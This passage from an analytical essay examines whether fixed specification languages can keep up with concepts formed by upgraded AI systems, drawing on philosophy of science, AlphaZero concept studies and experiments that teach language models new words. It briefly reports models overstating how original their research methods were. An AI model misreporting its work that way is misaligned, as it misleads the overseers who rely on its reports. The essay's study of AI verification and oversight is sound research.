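Both cases suggest that a specification language can fall behind and that people can extend it, but the work was slow. HyperLTL arrived 32 years after the requirement it was built to express. The seL4 team published its information-flow proof in 2013 and had not finished extending it to cover timing 13 years later. A developer who wanted to release upgrades every few months could not wait that long, although AI systems that write proofs may shorten the delay.

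There is also some support for the view that one language is enough. Goguen and Meseguer defined noninterference in ordinary mathematics, and the seL4 team has used Isabelle's general-purpose higher-order logic since its early proofs. Nobody had to extend that logic to deal with caches, but it didn't help with them until the team added terms for hidden state and the clock and tied those terms to real hardware. Whether caches outran the language depends on whether "the language" means the logic alone or the logic together with its designated terms.

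People discovered the problem with secrecy by asking what the users of a system needed, and they learned about timing channels by studying and attacking real machines. A verifier didn't reveal that the language was inadequate in either case. An LTL checker would have accepted the leaky program under any rule that also accepted the two safe ones, and the seL4 proof would have succeeded whether or not the caches leaked.

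The cases are less informative about concepts that nobody has yet. Security experts understood noninterference and timing channels long before they could check for them, so most of the delay came from working out how to check. If an upgraded robot found a new way to leak information, its makers would first have to notice the leak, and these cases don't show how long that would take.

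## How scientific concepts changed and what carried over

Scientists were revising their basic terms long before engineers began writing formal specifications. Some philosophers have concluded from this history that old statements can't be carried over once concepts change deeply enough. If so, a requirement written in an early system's terms might have no equivalent in a later system's terms. The individual cases give more reason to expect that requirements will carry over, at least those that people keep using under familiar conditions.

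### Kuhn and Feyerabend

In 1962 the historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both described successive scientific theories as "incommensurable", a word borrowed from mathematics, where it describes lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. Kuhn (1983) recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that both claimed the meanings of terms like "mass" and "element" often change along with the theory, and that when they do, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

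Both of them used the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's as an example. Physicists often treat Newton's laws as a special case of Einstein's that holds at low speeds. Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, accepts the algebra. If you add to the laws of relativity the condition that speeds are much lower than the speed of light, you can derive equations that look exactly like Newton's. But the symbols in those equations still stand for Einstein's quantities, such as a mass that can be converted into energy, whereas Newton's mass is always conserved. To turn the equations into Newton's laws, you have to change what the symbols mean, and that step isn't part of the derivation. Kuhn thinks the derivation explains why Newton's laws worked so well, but doesn't show that Einstein's theory contains them.

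In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, Feyerabend argues more broadly that no formal account of how one theory reduces to another can work for general theories. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, quotes the main steps of his argument. The principles that give an old term its meaning are often inconsistent with the new theory, so scientists drop them and lose the old meaning. Feyerabend concludes that the exact classical concepts can't be defined in relativistic terms, because any such definition would imply that light travels infinitely fast. Beth's theorem can't settle the question directly, because it applies to a single theory containing both vocabularies, and combining Newton's laws with Einstein's produces a contradiction.

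### Kuhn's later version

Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, restates the claim more narrowly, applying it mainly to kind terms, which are words like "dog" and "planet" that sort things into categories. Two kind terms in one vocabulary can't overlap unless one category includes the other, so no dog is also a cat. If people found an animal that was both, they would have to redraw the categories rather than just add a word for it.

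Astronomers changed which objects they counted as planets. In Ptolemy's astronomy the planets were Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, the Sun and the Moon. Copernicus removed the Sun and the Moon and added the Earth. The two categories share five members, but neither contains the other. Under the new definition, an old instruction to "observe every planet once a month" would no longer cover the Sun and the Moon, but it would cover the Earth, which astronomers can't observe from the outside with a telescope on the ground.

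On this version, only the few terms in the reorganised area change. McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's original thesis had always been about local differences, so he wasn't weakening it. Either way, the local version is much less of a threat to a specification. "Once a month" means the same to both astronomers, and the makers of an upgraded system could concentrate on the terms that had changed.

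### Davidson's reply

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, observes that Kuhn brilliantly describes the science of earlier periods in modern language. If readers can follow the description, the old concepts can't be completely inaccessible to them.

Davidson then considers a language that nobody could translate into ours at all. Its sentences would still have to be largely true. But our best account of truth, Tarski's, explains when a foreign sentence is true by translating it into our language. We have no separate grasp of truth that would let us recognise a language as largely true but untranslatable.

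We also have to assume that speakers are right about most things before we can interpret them. Suppose you and a friend are watching a ketch, a kind of two-masted sailing boat, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If your friend can see the boat clearly, you will probably conclude that they use "yawl" differently from you. You can work this out only because you agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat. Davidson therefore accepts that translation can fail in places, as long as it mostly succeeds.

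Davidson's argument is a good reason to doubt that an upgraded system could speak to its makers in a language they could never interpret. It is less reassuring about the system's internal workings. If a planner's internal signals could not be translated at all, the argument would give us a reason not to call them a language, but they would still control the robot.

Davidson also considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were really translating Plutonian. They might tell us so, but then we would wonder whether we had translated the Saturnians correctly.

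A sequence of upgrades could produce the same situation, with each version explaining its successor's concepts to the version before it. The makers could check the first explanation themselves but would have to trust the rest. Small losses would also add up. If each explanation preserved the meaning of 98 per cent of the requirements still intact, and nobody repaired the others, about 67 per cent would be intact after 20 upgrades.

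### Learning a language without translating it

Kuhn replied to such critics that understanding a language doesn't require translating it. *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes how a historian who finds nonsense in an old text often discovers that some of its words had different meanings. For example, the word that translators of Aristotle render as "motion" covers every change with a beginning and an end, not only changes of place. The historian can learn to use the word as Aristotle did without finding a modern equivalent.

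Sankey (1991), in *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, defends the distinction between translating a language and understanding it. Translation is a relation between two languages and succeeds only if one can express what the other does, whereas understanding is a relation between a person and a language. Children understand their first language before they have another to translate it into, and people who grow up with two languages don't need to translate either one to understand it.

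This helps the makers of an upgraded system more than it helps their verifier. The verifier might learn exactly how the robot uses a new concept and still be unable to express it in the old specification language. To use that knowledge in an acceptance test, the verifier would have to extend the language.

Sankey thinks people can extend a natural language like English without limit, but that a theory's special vocabulary can't include a term for something the theory rules out. The delivery robot's theory, for example, gives each object a single position, so its vocabulary can't include a term for a patch of ice that covers half the street. To add one, the robot's makers would have to change the theory too.

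Kuhn adds that anyone who uses two vocabularies has to keep track of which one a term belongs to. An astronomer who knows both Ptolemy's and Copernicus's must remember whose sense of "planet" is meant in a conversation. People who write specifications can distinguish the two senses with labels such as "planet-1" and "planet-2", as long as nobody later drops the labels.

### Gold and water

Some terms have changed little through scientific revolutions. Kuhn accepts that "gold" has referred to nearly the same samples throughout its history, although chemists can now identify it by its atomic number, 79. An old rule that a coin must be pure gold needs no translation, and modern tests detect more forgeries.

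The meaning of "water" changed more. Chemists in 1750 regarded being liquid as essential to water, whereas H₂O can also be ice or steam. If someone translated an old rule to keep water out of a pipe as "no H₂O", a pipe full of slightly humid air would violate it. Kuhn accepts that a modern chemist can pick out the old category with a longer description: H₂O whose molecules are closely packed and move rapidly past one another. Hard cases remain, such as whether heavy water counts, but they wouldn't matter for most plumbing.

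Norton compares the stability of reference to counting coins by weight. If a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5, you can be confident that it holds ten, because there is no such thing as 10.2 coins. Similarly, a term can keep its reference through large changes of theory if, as with "gold", nothing else is close to what people were using it to refer to. According to Norton, the standard examples of unstable reference, including "mass", do not show that reference is unstable if the possible referents are this clearly separated. But relativity has two quantities that are both very close to Newton's mass at low speeds.

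### The two masses

One of these quantities is rest mass, which is the same at every speed. The other is relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Lecture slides from NYU give the relation between them:

*m*_R = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *m* is the rest mass, *m*_R the relativistic mass, *v* the speed of the object and *c* the speed of light.

Newton's followers believed that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of rest mass. They also believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which at high speeds is true only of relativistic mass. No quantity has both properties. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there is no fact about which of the two they meant. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of the argument, Newtonian "mass" partially refers to both. On Field's account, a sentence containing the word is true if it is true of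 both quantities, false if it is false of both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

A verifier could treat an old requirement the same way. Suppose physicists before Einstein had written the rule "no machine may fire a particle with a mass above 2 units", and a machine fires particles with a rest mass of 1 unit.

- At a tenth of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1/√0.99, or about 1.005 units. The two masses differ by 0.5 per cent, and the machine passes on either reading.
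- At nine tenths of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1/√0.19, or about 2.3 units. The machine passes if "mass" means rest mass and fails if it means relativistic mass.

The old rule stays usable in the old range and becomes ambiguous outside it. The speed at which it becomes ambiguous also depends on the limit it sets. If the rule had set a limit of 1.003 units, it would already be ambiguous at a tenth of the speed of light. For a 50-kilogram delivery robot moving at 10 metres per second, the two masses differ by about 30 trillionths of a gram, so no practical rule about the robot's mass would be affected.

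Outside the old range, the reason for the rule may settle what it should mean. If the rule was meant to protect a target from damage, relativistic mass is the better reading, because it rises with momentum and energy. If it was meant to allow light particles such as electrons and exclude heavier kinds, rest mass is better. Physicists today usually mean rest mass by "mass", so someone who copied the old rule word for word into a modern specification without considering its purpose could weaken it.

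The makers could also record how they determine what a term applies to. Kuhn describes two ways to learn Newton's "mass". Some students learn it from the acceleration that a known force produces, so they take Newton's second law for granted and treat the law of gravity as a discovery. Others learn it from gravitational attraction and treat the second law as the discovery. Both groups apply the word to the same things as long as Newton's theory works. If astronomers then found that the Moon's orbit didn't fit the theory, the first group would be willing to revise the law of gravity but not the second law, and the other group would prefer the reverse. Similarly, two engineers could agree on every past case of "obstacle" but disagree when an upgrade produced an unfamiliar case.

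Philosophers still dispute whether "mass" supports Kuhn's claim, and Yang (2021), in *Organon F*, argues that it doesn't. Pärnpuu's (2016) master's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, applies Feyerabend's version of the claim to AI systems. It treats changes like the one from Newton to Einstein as the hardest kind for a system with fixed goals, because neither logical analysis nor more data would be enough to carry the goals across. That seems too pessimistic. A system that understood relativity could calculate both masses and identify the cases in which they lead to the same verdict, so somebody would have to decide only the remaining cases.

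### The metre

Scientists have sometimes planned a change of meaning so that old requirements would still apply. From 1889 the metre was the distance between two marks on a platinum–iridium bar kept near Paris. In 1960 an international conference redefined it as 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of a particular orange-red light from krypton atoms. In 1983 the conference replaced that with the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

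The conference chose these awkward numbers so that each new metre would match the previous one within measurement error. Dividing the second by a rounder 300,000,000 would have made the metre about 0.7 millimetres shorter and every existing ruler slightly wrong. With the number it chose, a rule that a robot must stop within 10 metres still meant the same distance to within a few hundred-millionths of a metre.

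Each definition was much more precise than the one before, which kept small disagreements from adding up over many revisions the way the repeated 10 per cent cuts to the two-second limit in "about to step out" do. Laboratories could compare lengths with the bar to roughly one part in ten million, and with the krypton light to about four parts in a billion, so the second change could introduce much less error than the first.

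Even this careful revision changed the status of some statements. Before 1960 the bar was one metre long by definition, but afterwards people could measure it and find that its length was slightly different. Physicists measured the speed of light in metres per second until 1983, when its value became exact by definition, so an instruction to measure it more accurately in those units no longer makes sense.

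The makers of an upgraded system could adopt a similar policy and accept a new designation only if it agreed with the old one wherever they could apply both. This works well when there is one quantity and several ways to measure it, as with length. It couldn't have worked for "mass", because no choice of number makes rest mass and relativistic mass agree at nine tenths of the speed of light.

### Phlogiston

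Sometimes scientists drop a term altogether. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that things burn because they are rich in a substance called phlogiston, which they release into the air. Kuhn stresses how much this theory explained. For example, it held that metals resemble one another because each consists of an earth combined with phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier and his allies replaced it with a theory in which burning things combine with oxygen.

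If a new theory implies that a term applies to nothing, prohibitions that use the term no longer forbid anything, and requirements that use it become impossible to meet. Suppose a chemist had written the rule "nobody may enter a cellar whose air is saturated with phlogiston", and tested cellars by lowering a candle to see whether it went out. According to the oxygen theory, no air contains phlogiston, so every cellar would pass, including one with no oxygen. A smelter could not obey the instruction "give the ore enough phlogiston to turn it into metal", even though heating ore with charcoal still produced metal. The makers of an upgrade could catch many such failures by checking that the translated rules still reject cases they know to be bad.

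The chemist could repair the cellar rule by going back to the candle and prohibiting air that puts it out, or by prohibiting air with too little oxygen. Neither version fully states what the rule was for, because carbon monoxide can kill people while the candle keeps burning.

Replacing each old term with one new term may not work either. Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. "Dephlogisticated air is pleasant to breathe" is true of oxygen, but "dephlogisticated air is what remains when you remove phlogiston from ordinary air" describes a process that never happens. Sankey, citing the philosopher Philip Kitcher, notes that some old terms match new ones only in particular uses. People would then have to translate a specification sentence by sentence, which is slower than Goguen and Burstall's method of mapping each term once.

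When chemists gave up phlogiston, they also lost their explanation of why metals are so alike. Kuhn reports that for much of the nineteenth century they didn't count failing to explain such similarities against a theory. Quantum mechanics later made explanations of this kind possible again. An upgraded system might likewise abandon a crude concept that had tracked something its makers cared about, creating a new gap in the specification.

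### What scientists had that developers may lack

Scientists usually had a long time to sort out their concepts. Newton published his laws in 1687, and Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Even for the metre, eight years passed between the international recommendation of a value for the speed of light and the definition based on it. Developers who upgraded a system every month would produce 96 versions in that time.

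They also had instruments that both sides trusted. A balance gives the same reading whether its owner believes Newton or Einstein, and a candle goes out in bad air whatever chemists call the air. But an upgrade may replace the robot's cameras along with its concepts, which removes the common measurements people would use to compare old terms with new ones. De Blanc's method doesn't cover this case, since it assumes the sensors stay the same.

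Rival scientists also had strong reasons to look for mistakes in each other's work. Kuhn thinks communities rather than individuals judge new theories, and that they can do so only when the old and new vocabularies overlap in major ways. A company's latest system might have only a few reviewers, and it might understand the new concepts better than any of them.

Even with more time, scientists couldn't have written their translations in advance because, as Kuhn points out, people can restate an old theory as a special case of a new one only with the new theory to guide them. Newton's followers could at least have recorded the speeds at which they had tested their laws. Kuhn objects to limiting a theory to conditions that people have already tested, because scientists would then never discover where it fails. This objection is serious for research but less serious for an acceptance test, which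 can send untested cases to people for a decision.

Developers can keep an old version of a system and run it beside the new one, whereas historians of science cannot ask Priestley what he would have called a newly discovered gas. If both versions judge the same recorded street scenes, their disagreements will show where an old term has become ambiguous. But the comparison covers only the scenes that people think to include, so it can miss ambiguities, just as a laboratory that compared the two kinds of mass using trains and cannonballs would have found no difference.

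## How far AI systems' concepts depart from human ones

Historians can read what Ptolemy and Priestley wrote, but an AI system's concepts are patterns in the numbers inside a network, and researchers have to find those patterns before they can compare them with human concepts. The most detailed attempt to find concepts that people don't already have is in chess.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

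AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search of possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new concepts in the network and tried to teach them to grandmasters. PNAS published a version in 2025.

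They assumed that each concept corresponds to a list of weights, one for each of the thousands of numbers that a layer of the network produces when it processes a position. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the position a score for that concept. The list for "safe king", for example, should give high scores to positions where the king is safe.

They searched for these lists without deciding beforehand what they would mean:

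1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 points stronger on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, and collected positions in which the two preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they recorded the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and several lines that it rated as worse.
3. They looked for a list of weights that gave higher scores to the chosen line than to the worse ones, while keeping as many weights as possible at zero. (If the point of a plan was to avoid something, they looked for lower scores instead.)

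Researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On new positions, the weights for themes from a standard set of strategy puzzles put 92 per cent of comparisons in the right order, compared with 76 per cent for the concepts used by Stockfish, another chess program. Shifting the network's activations towards a strategic concept also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these concepts to choose moves.

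Schut and colleagues applied two filters to the candidate concepts they found in AlphaZero. The first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right move in a concept's positions, could learn the concept from examples. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second tested for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the network's response to AlphaZero's games than from its response to the human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

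The same data gave a rough measure of how much AlphaZero's games contain that human games don't. In the layer searched for new concepts, the network's responses varied in 8,269 independent ways for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5 per cent, even though the positions themselves were about equally varied.

However, these comparisons are between games rather than between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones, so an idea could pass the novelty filter without being new to grandmasters. They may understand it well but seldom play it because it is too risky when they are short of time.

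### Teaching the grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four players scored higher after studying the solutions, going from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the gains ranged from one to five more correct answers. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards.

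The players' improvement is encouraging but not conclusive. No control group studied unrelated puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. But the players may have learned more than their scores show, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes before choosing a different one.

In a puzzle for one of the concepts the players were learning, White can immediately put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it elsewhere, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and only then retreats it to the natural square. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed, which makes a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

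### Concepts without names

Nobody had a word for that concept, but Schut and colleagues could describe it in ordinary chess terms as improving your own pieces while restricting your opponent's, and exploiting the weaknesses that result. They note that players have long used bishop moves to provoke weaknesses, but that the sacrifice that follows may be new. They think AlphaZero differs from people partly in which familiar considerations it treats as relevant. For example, it puts less weight on the value of the pieces and more on space. Explaining much of this difference would require no new basic terms.

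The concept is outside the specification gap because a formal language could, in principle, also define it by writing out AlphaZero's whole calculation, though the definition would be unmanageably long. AlphaZero receives only the board and the record of the game, so chess can't show whether AI systems will form concepts like "about to step out", which depend on facts that the old vocabulary leaves out.

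The grandmasters learned each concept from examples, without a name or a definition. Makers of an upgraded system could try to pick out a new concept the same way, by training people to recognise it and using their judgements in the acceptance test. But the grandmasters still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the later puzzles. Recognising a concept may be easier than finding the best move, but a verifier would need much more reliable judges.

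### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent words for machine concepts. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, and although they cite the chess study, they don't try to measure the difference. They expect careful inspection to reveal differences even between concepts that seem shared.

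Hewitt and colleagues use the example of a single unit that OpenAI researchers found inside a neural network, which tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The OpenAI researchers called it a "sentiment neuron", but Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version of sentiment its own label, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet identified. This is good advice for people who write specifications, because a verifier could easily treat a robot's internal signal labelled "obstacle" as if it meant what the specification means by "obstacle".

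The paper accepts that people may be able to describe any machine concept in existing words, if they use enough of them, although its title sounds like an argument that fixed languages fall behind. It objects that long descriptions are too cumbersome to use. People could manage without the word "house", but they would have to repeat the description every time and couldn't easily form words like "houseboat". If a new word only abbreviates a long description, adding it is a definitional extension, which someone who favours one fixed language can accept.

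### Models that explain the words they learn

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then tested whether Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google, could learn a new word and explain it in ordinary English. Language models represent each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers. The researchers added a list for an invented word and adjusted only those numbers. For one concept, they trained the word on questions paired with single-sentence answers. After training, using the word to request an answer made the model reply in about one sentence.

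They next asked the model 12 questions about what the word meant, and a stronger model summarised the replies as a plain-English explanation. To test the explanation, they used it in place of the invented word in a request and measured how the model behaved.

They did this for seven concepts, training each word on 700 questions and testing it on 100 others. In the table, 0 per cent is the model's usual behaviour and 100 per cent is the behaviour in the training examples. For instance, the model's usual answers averaged 787 words and the short training answers averaged 90, so answers averaging about 439 words would score 50 per cent.

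| Concept | Invented word | Explanation | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the explanations worked nearly as well as the invented words and much better than single synonyms. The clearest failure was the word that made the model overuse "like". Even the score of 32 per cent may be too high, because Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the stronger model based its explanation partly on how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies, not only on Gemma's account of its behaviour.

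An explanation can also score well without stating the concept correctly. The explanation for "wrong answers" recommended random words, strings of characters, misspellings and refusals. Following it produced answers that another model rated as more wrong than the training examples. But it leaves out other kinds of wrong answer, such as the wrong date for a battle given in a clear, confident sentence. For an acceptance test, the makers would need an explanation that covers the right cases, which is harder to find than one that triggers the behaviour.

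Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. In an early experiment, the model suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". An upgraded system that explains its own terms may likewise use a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense. Reading the explanation might not reveal this, but testing it on cases could.

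The main limitation of these results is that all seven concepts were human ones that the researchers had described in English to the model that wrote the training examples. The experiments therefore show that a model can often put a concept into words when suitable words exist, but they did not test concepts that lack such words.

Another experiment used something closer to a machine concept: answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. A trained word produced such answers 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent with five examples in the request. People can state this concept in a sentence, but they have to run Gemini to tell whether an answer fits it, because reading the answer isn't enough. Makers could refer to such a concept in a specification by naming the procedure that measures it, as long as they kept the same version of Gemini.

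It also isn't clear how far the method extends to other concepts. The blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, which summarises both papers, acknowledges that nobody has worked out when models can explain what they have learned. It suggests they may do worse on concepts less closely tied to particular words.

### Whether models converge

Some researchers expect AI systems to become more alike in how they represent the world. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested that this happens because capable models are all learning about the same reality. They compared image models with text models, using pictures paired with captions. For each pair, they listed the pictures that the image model represented as most similar to the picture, and the captions that the text model represented as most similar to the caption. They then counted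 how many of the listed captions belonged to the listed pictures.

Better language models tended to agree more with image models about which items are similar, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. At that score, if each model listed the ten items most similar to a given one, an average of about 1.6 would appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

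Later tests have given mixed results. In "Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings" (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the internal representations of different text models without any matched examples. This would be hard if the models didn't share much of their structure. But in "Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores because of their size. When they corrected for this, most of the evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement disappeared, though the models were still similar to some extent in which items they placed close together.

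Even if models' concepts do converge, that doesn't show how far they are from human ones, because two models can share a concept that people don't have. For instance, the odd meaning of "lack" worked in both Gemma and Gemini, although both come from Google and may have learned it from similar data. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that the gap between people and machines will close. They note that models can respond drastically differently to inputs that people consider almost identical, such as prompts that differ by one meaningless word.

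Similarity between models would still make it easier for the makers of an upgraded robot to find the old system's concepts in the new one. But a high average score doesn't guarantee this for any particular concept. Two models could agree about nearly every street scene and still differ on whether the person reading a phone belongs in the same category as the person about to step out. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents gives a stronger guarantee, but only for concepts that meet its conditions.

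### Reused ideas

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and on research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas. If capable systems regularly formed new concepts, we might expect their research to contain more new ideas.

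In a more direct test of originality, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training technique that would match the gains from a recent human invention neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. After an adjustment for its slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

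Both models' reports overstated how original their methods were, even though the models' reasoning showed that they had built on existing work. If an upgraded system can propose new terms for its specification, its makers should first try to define each concept in the old vocabulary, rather than assume it is new because the system presents it that way.

Neither study shows that the models lack new concepts. Owen and Bye's test used a single invention, and newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training also failed to match its results, so carrying out the idea was difficult as well as thinking of it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports an earlier round of the Epoch tests, found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. A system's network might also contain unfamiliar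 concepts that never appear in its research proposals, just as AlphaZero's network contained some before anyone extracted them.

In mathematics, by contrast, an AI system invented the code in the Unique Games proof that an expert found so alien. One possible reason is that checking a mathematical idea takes far fewer resources than testing a new training technique, so a system can try strange ideas. A system can be original in one field and derivative in another, so people writing a specification can't assume that every upgrade will bring new concepts.

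### Distance and capability

These studies give some support to the worry's first premise, that capable systems form new concepts. The chess study is the best evidence, since AlphaZero used ideas that some of the world's best players missed until they saw its solutions. The studies give much weaker support to the second premise, that the old vocabulary can't express some of these concepts. Researchers could describe the chess concept discussed above in ordinary terms, and the concepts in the main language-model experiments had ordinary descriptions from the start.

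The methods Schut and colleagues used would probably have missed a concept that was beyond human language. They looked only for concepts that a simple weighted sum could detect, and their first filter kept only those that another network could learn from examples. The 97.6 per cent of candidates that failed this filter may have included some that were important but hard to teach, along with many that were trivial or meaningless.

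None of the studies measures how the distance between human and machine concepts changes with capability. Schut and colleagues used two versions of AlphaZero with different strengths, but only to choose positions. Hewitt and colleagues trained their words in one small model. Huh and colleagues compared models of different abilities, but mainly with one another rather than with people. Researchers could get closer to an answer by extracting concepts from a series of AlphaZero versions and comparing each set with the same human games. They would also have to test whether people could describe those concepts, because a concept can be absent from human games yet easy to put into words.

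## Whether the gap grows with capability

The claim that the specification gap grows with capability could mean that upgrades bring more concepts the old language can't express, that such concepts make up a larger share of the new ones, that new concepts take more work to describe, or that more depends on the concepts the language lacks. Evidence that one of these is growing isn't evidence about the others.

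### Four measures

The makers of a system have to add a term for each new concept that the old language can't define. The share of new concepts it can't define is a better guide than their number to how much of a typical upgrade the verifier can check. This share can fall while the number rises, if the number of new concepts that the old language can define grows proportionally faster.

If a concept has a definition, the effort of describing it depends on the definition's length. If it doesn't, the effort goes into designating a new term and testing it. For example, 300 labelled street scenes were enough to show with reasonable confidence that a delivery robot misapplied "about to step out" in less than 1 per cent of scenes. To show the same for 0.1 per cent, its makers would need about 3,000 scenes, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so ten times the accuracy on this one concept takes about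 ten times the labelling.

The harm at stake can grow without any new concepts. Suppose the robot weighs 50 kilograms and its language still has no term for "about to step out". At 2 metres per second, it hits a person with 100 joules of energy. If an upgrade lets it travel at 10 metres per second, it hits them with 2,500 joules, though the language still lacks only that one term. Of the four measures, the harm at stake has the simplest reason to grow, because more capable systems can do more and people give them more to do. It can also be the easiest to limit using terms the language already has. A rule against exceeding 2 metres per second keeps the energy to at most 100 joules whatever concepts the planner uses, but it also prevents faster deliveries.

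Nobody seems to have tracked any of these measures for one specification language over several generations of a system.

### Two rates

Even if each upgrade brings more inexpressible concepts than the last, the gap need not widen, because people can add terms. The concepts that still lack terms form a backlog. After each upgrade, the backlog is its previous size plus the number of new inexpressible concepts, minus the number of terms people can add (or zero, if that would be negative).

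Suppose five successive upgrades introduce 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 concepts that the specification language can't express. The table shows the backlog for four capacities to add terms.

| Upgrade | New concepts | Capacity stays at 10 | Capacity starts at 10 and grows by half each time | Capacity starts at 10 and doubles | Capacity starts at 4 and doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
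| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | 80 | 110 | 36 | 0 | 31 |

With a fixed capacity of 10, the makers keep up for two upgrades and then fall behind quickly. If their capacity doubles along with the arrivals, no backlog forms, as long as they start with enough. A capacity that grows by half each time keeps up for only the first three upgrades, so a few early successes are weak evidence that a language will keep up.

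These numbers are invented, but they show how the three views differ. People who expect a fixed language to fall further behind think concepts will arrive faster than anyone can add terms for them. People who want the language to grow with the system think the capacity to add terms can keep pace. People who think one language is enough expect only zeros in the column of new concepts.

The makers could also prevent a backlog by delaying each upgrade until the language can express its new concepts. If they can add 10 terms a month, an upgrade with 20 inexpressible concepts is delayed by two months, one with 40 by four months and one with 80 by eight. A developer with competitors may be unwilling to wait, and Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system that starts work before its verifier has finished will act for some time in a form that nobody has approved.

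There is little evidence about either rate. The extensions for secrecy and timing took years or decades, which suggests a low capacity, but the people who made them did most of the work without the AI systems now available. The chess experiments found ideas that were new to grandmasters, but the one idea described in detail needed no new basic terms.

Several papers from 2026 prove limits on how far anyone can verify a system that improves itself. These results may not show that the gap grows, depending on what each one is about.

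### Better search and wider reach

Lu's experiment with small logic programs separates two kinds of improvement. An agent may get better at finding solutions its set-up already accepts, or the set-up may come to accept solutions it used to exclude. In 36,864 paired runs, each comparing a search that used feedback with one that didn't, feedback made the search faster but left the set of reachable targets unchanged. With eight inputs, allowing changes to every operation, rather than only those nearest the inputs, enlarged that set from 81 to 2,187 targets.

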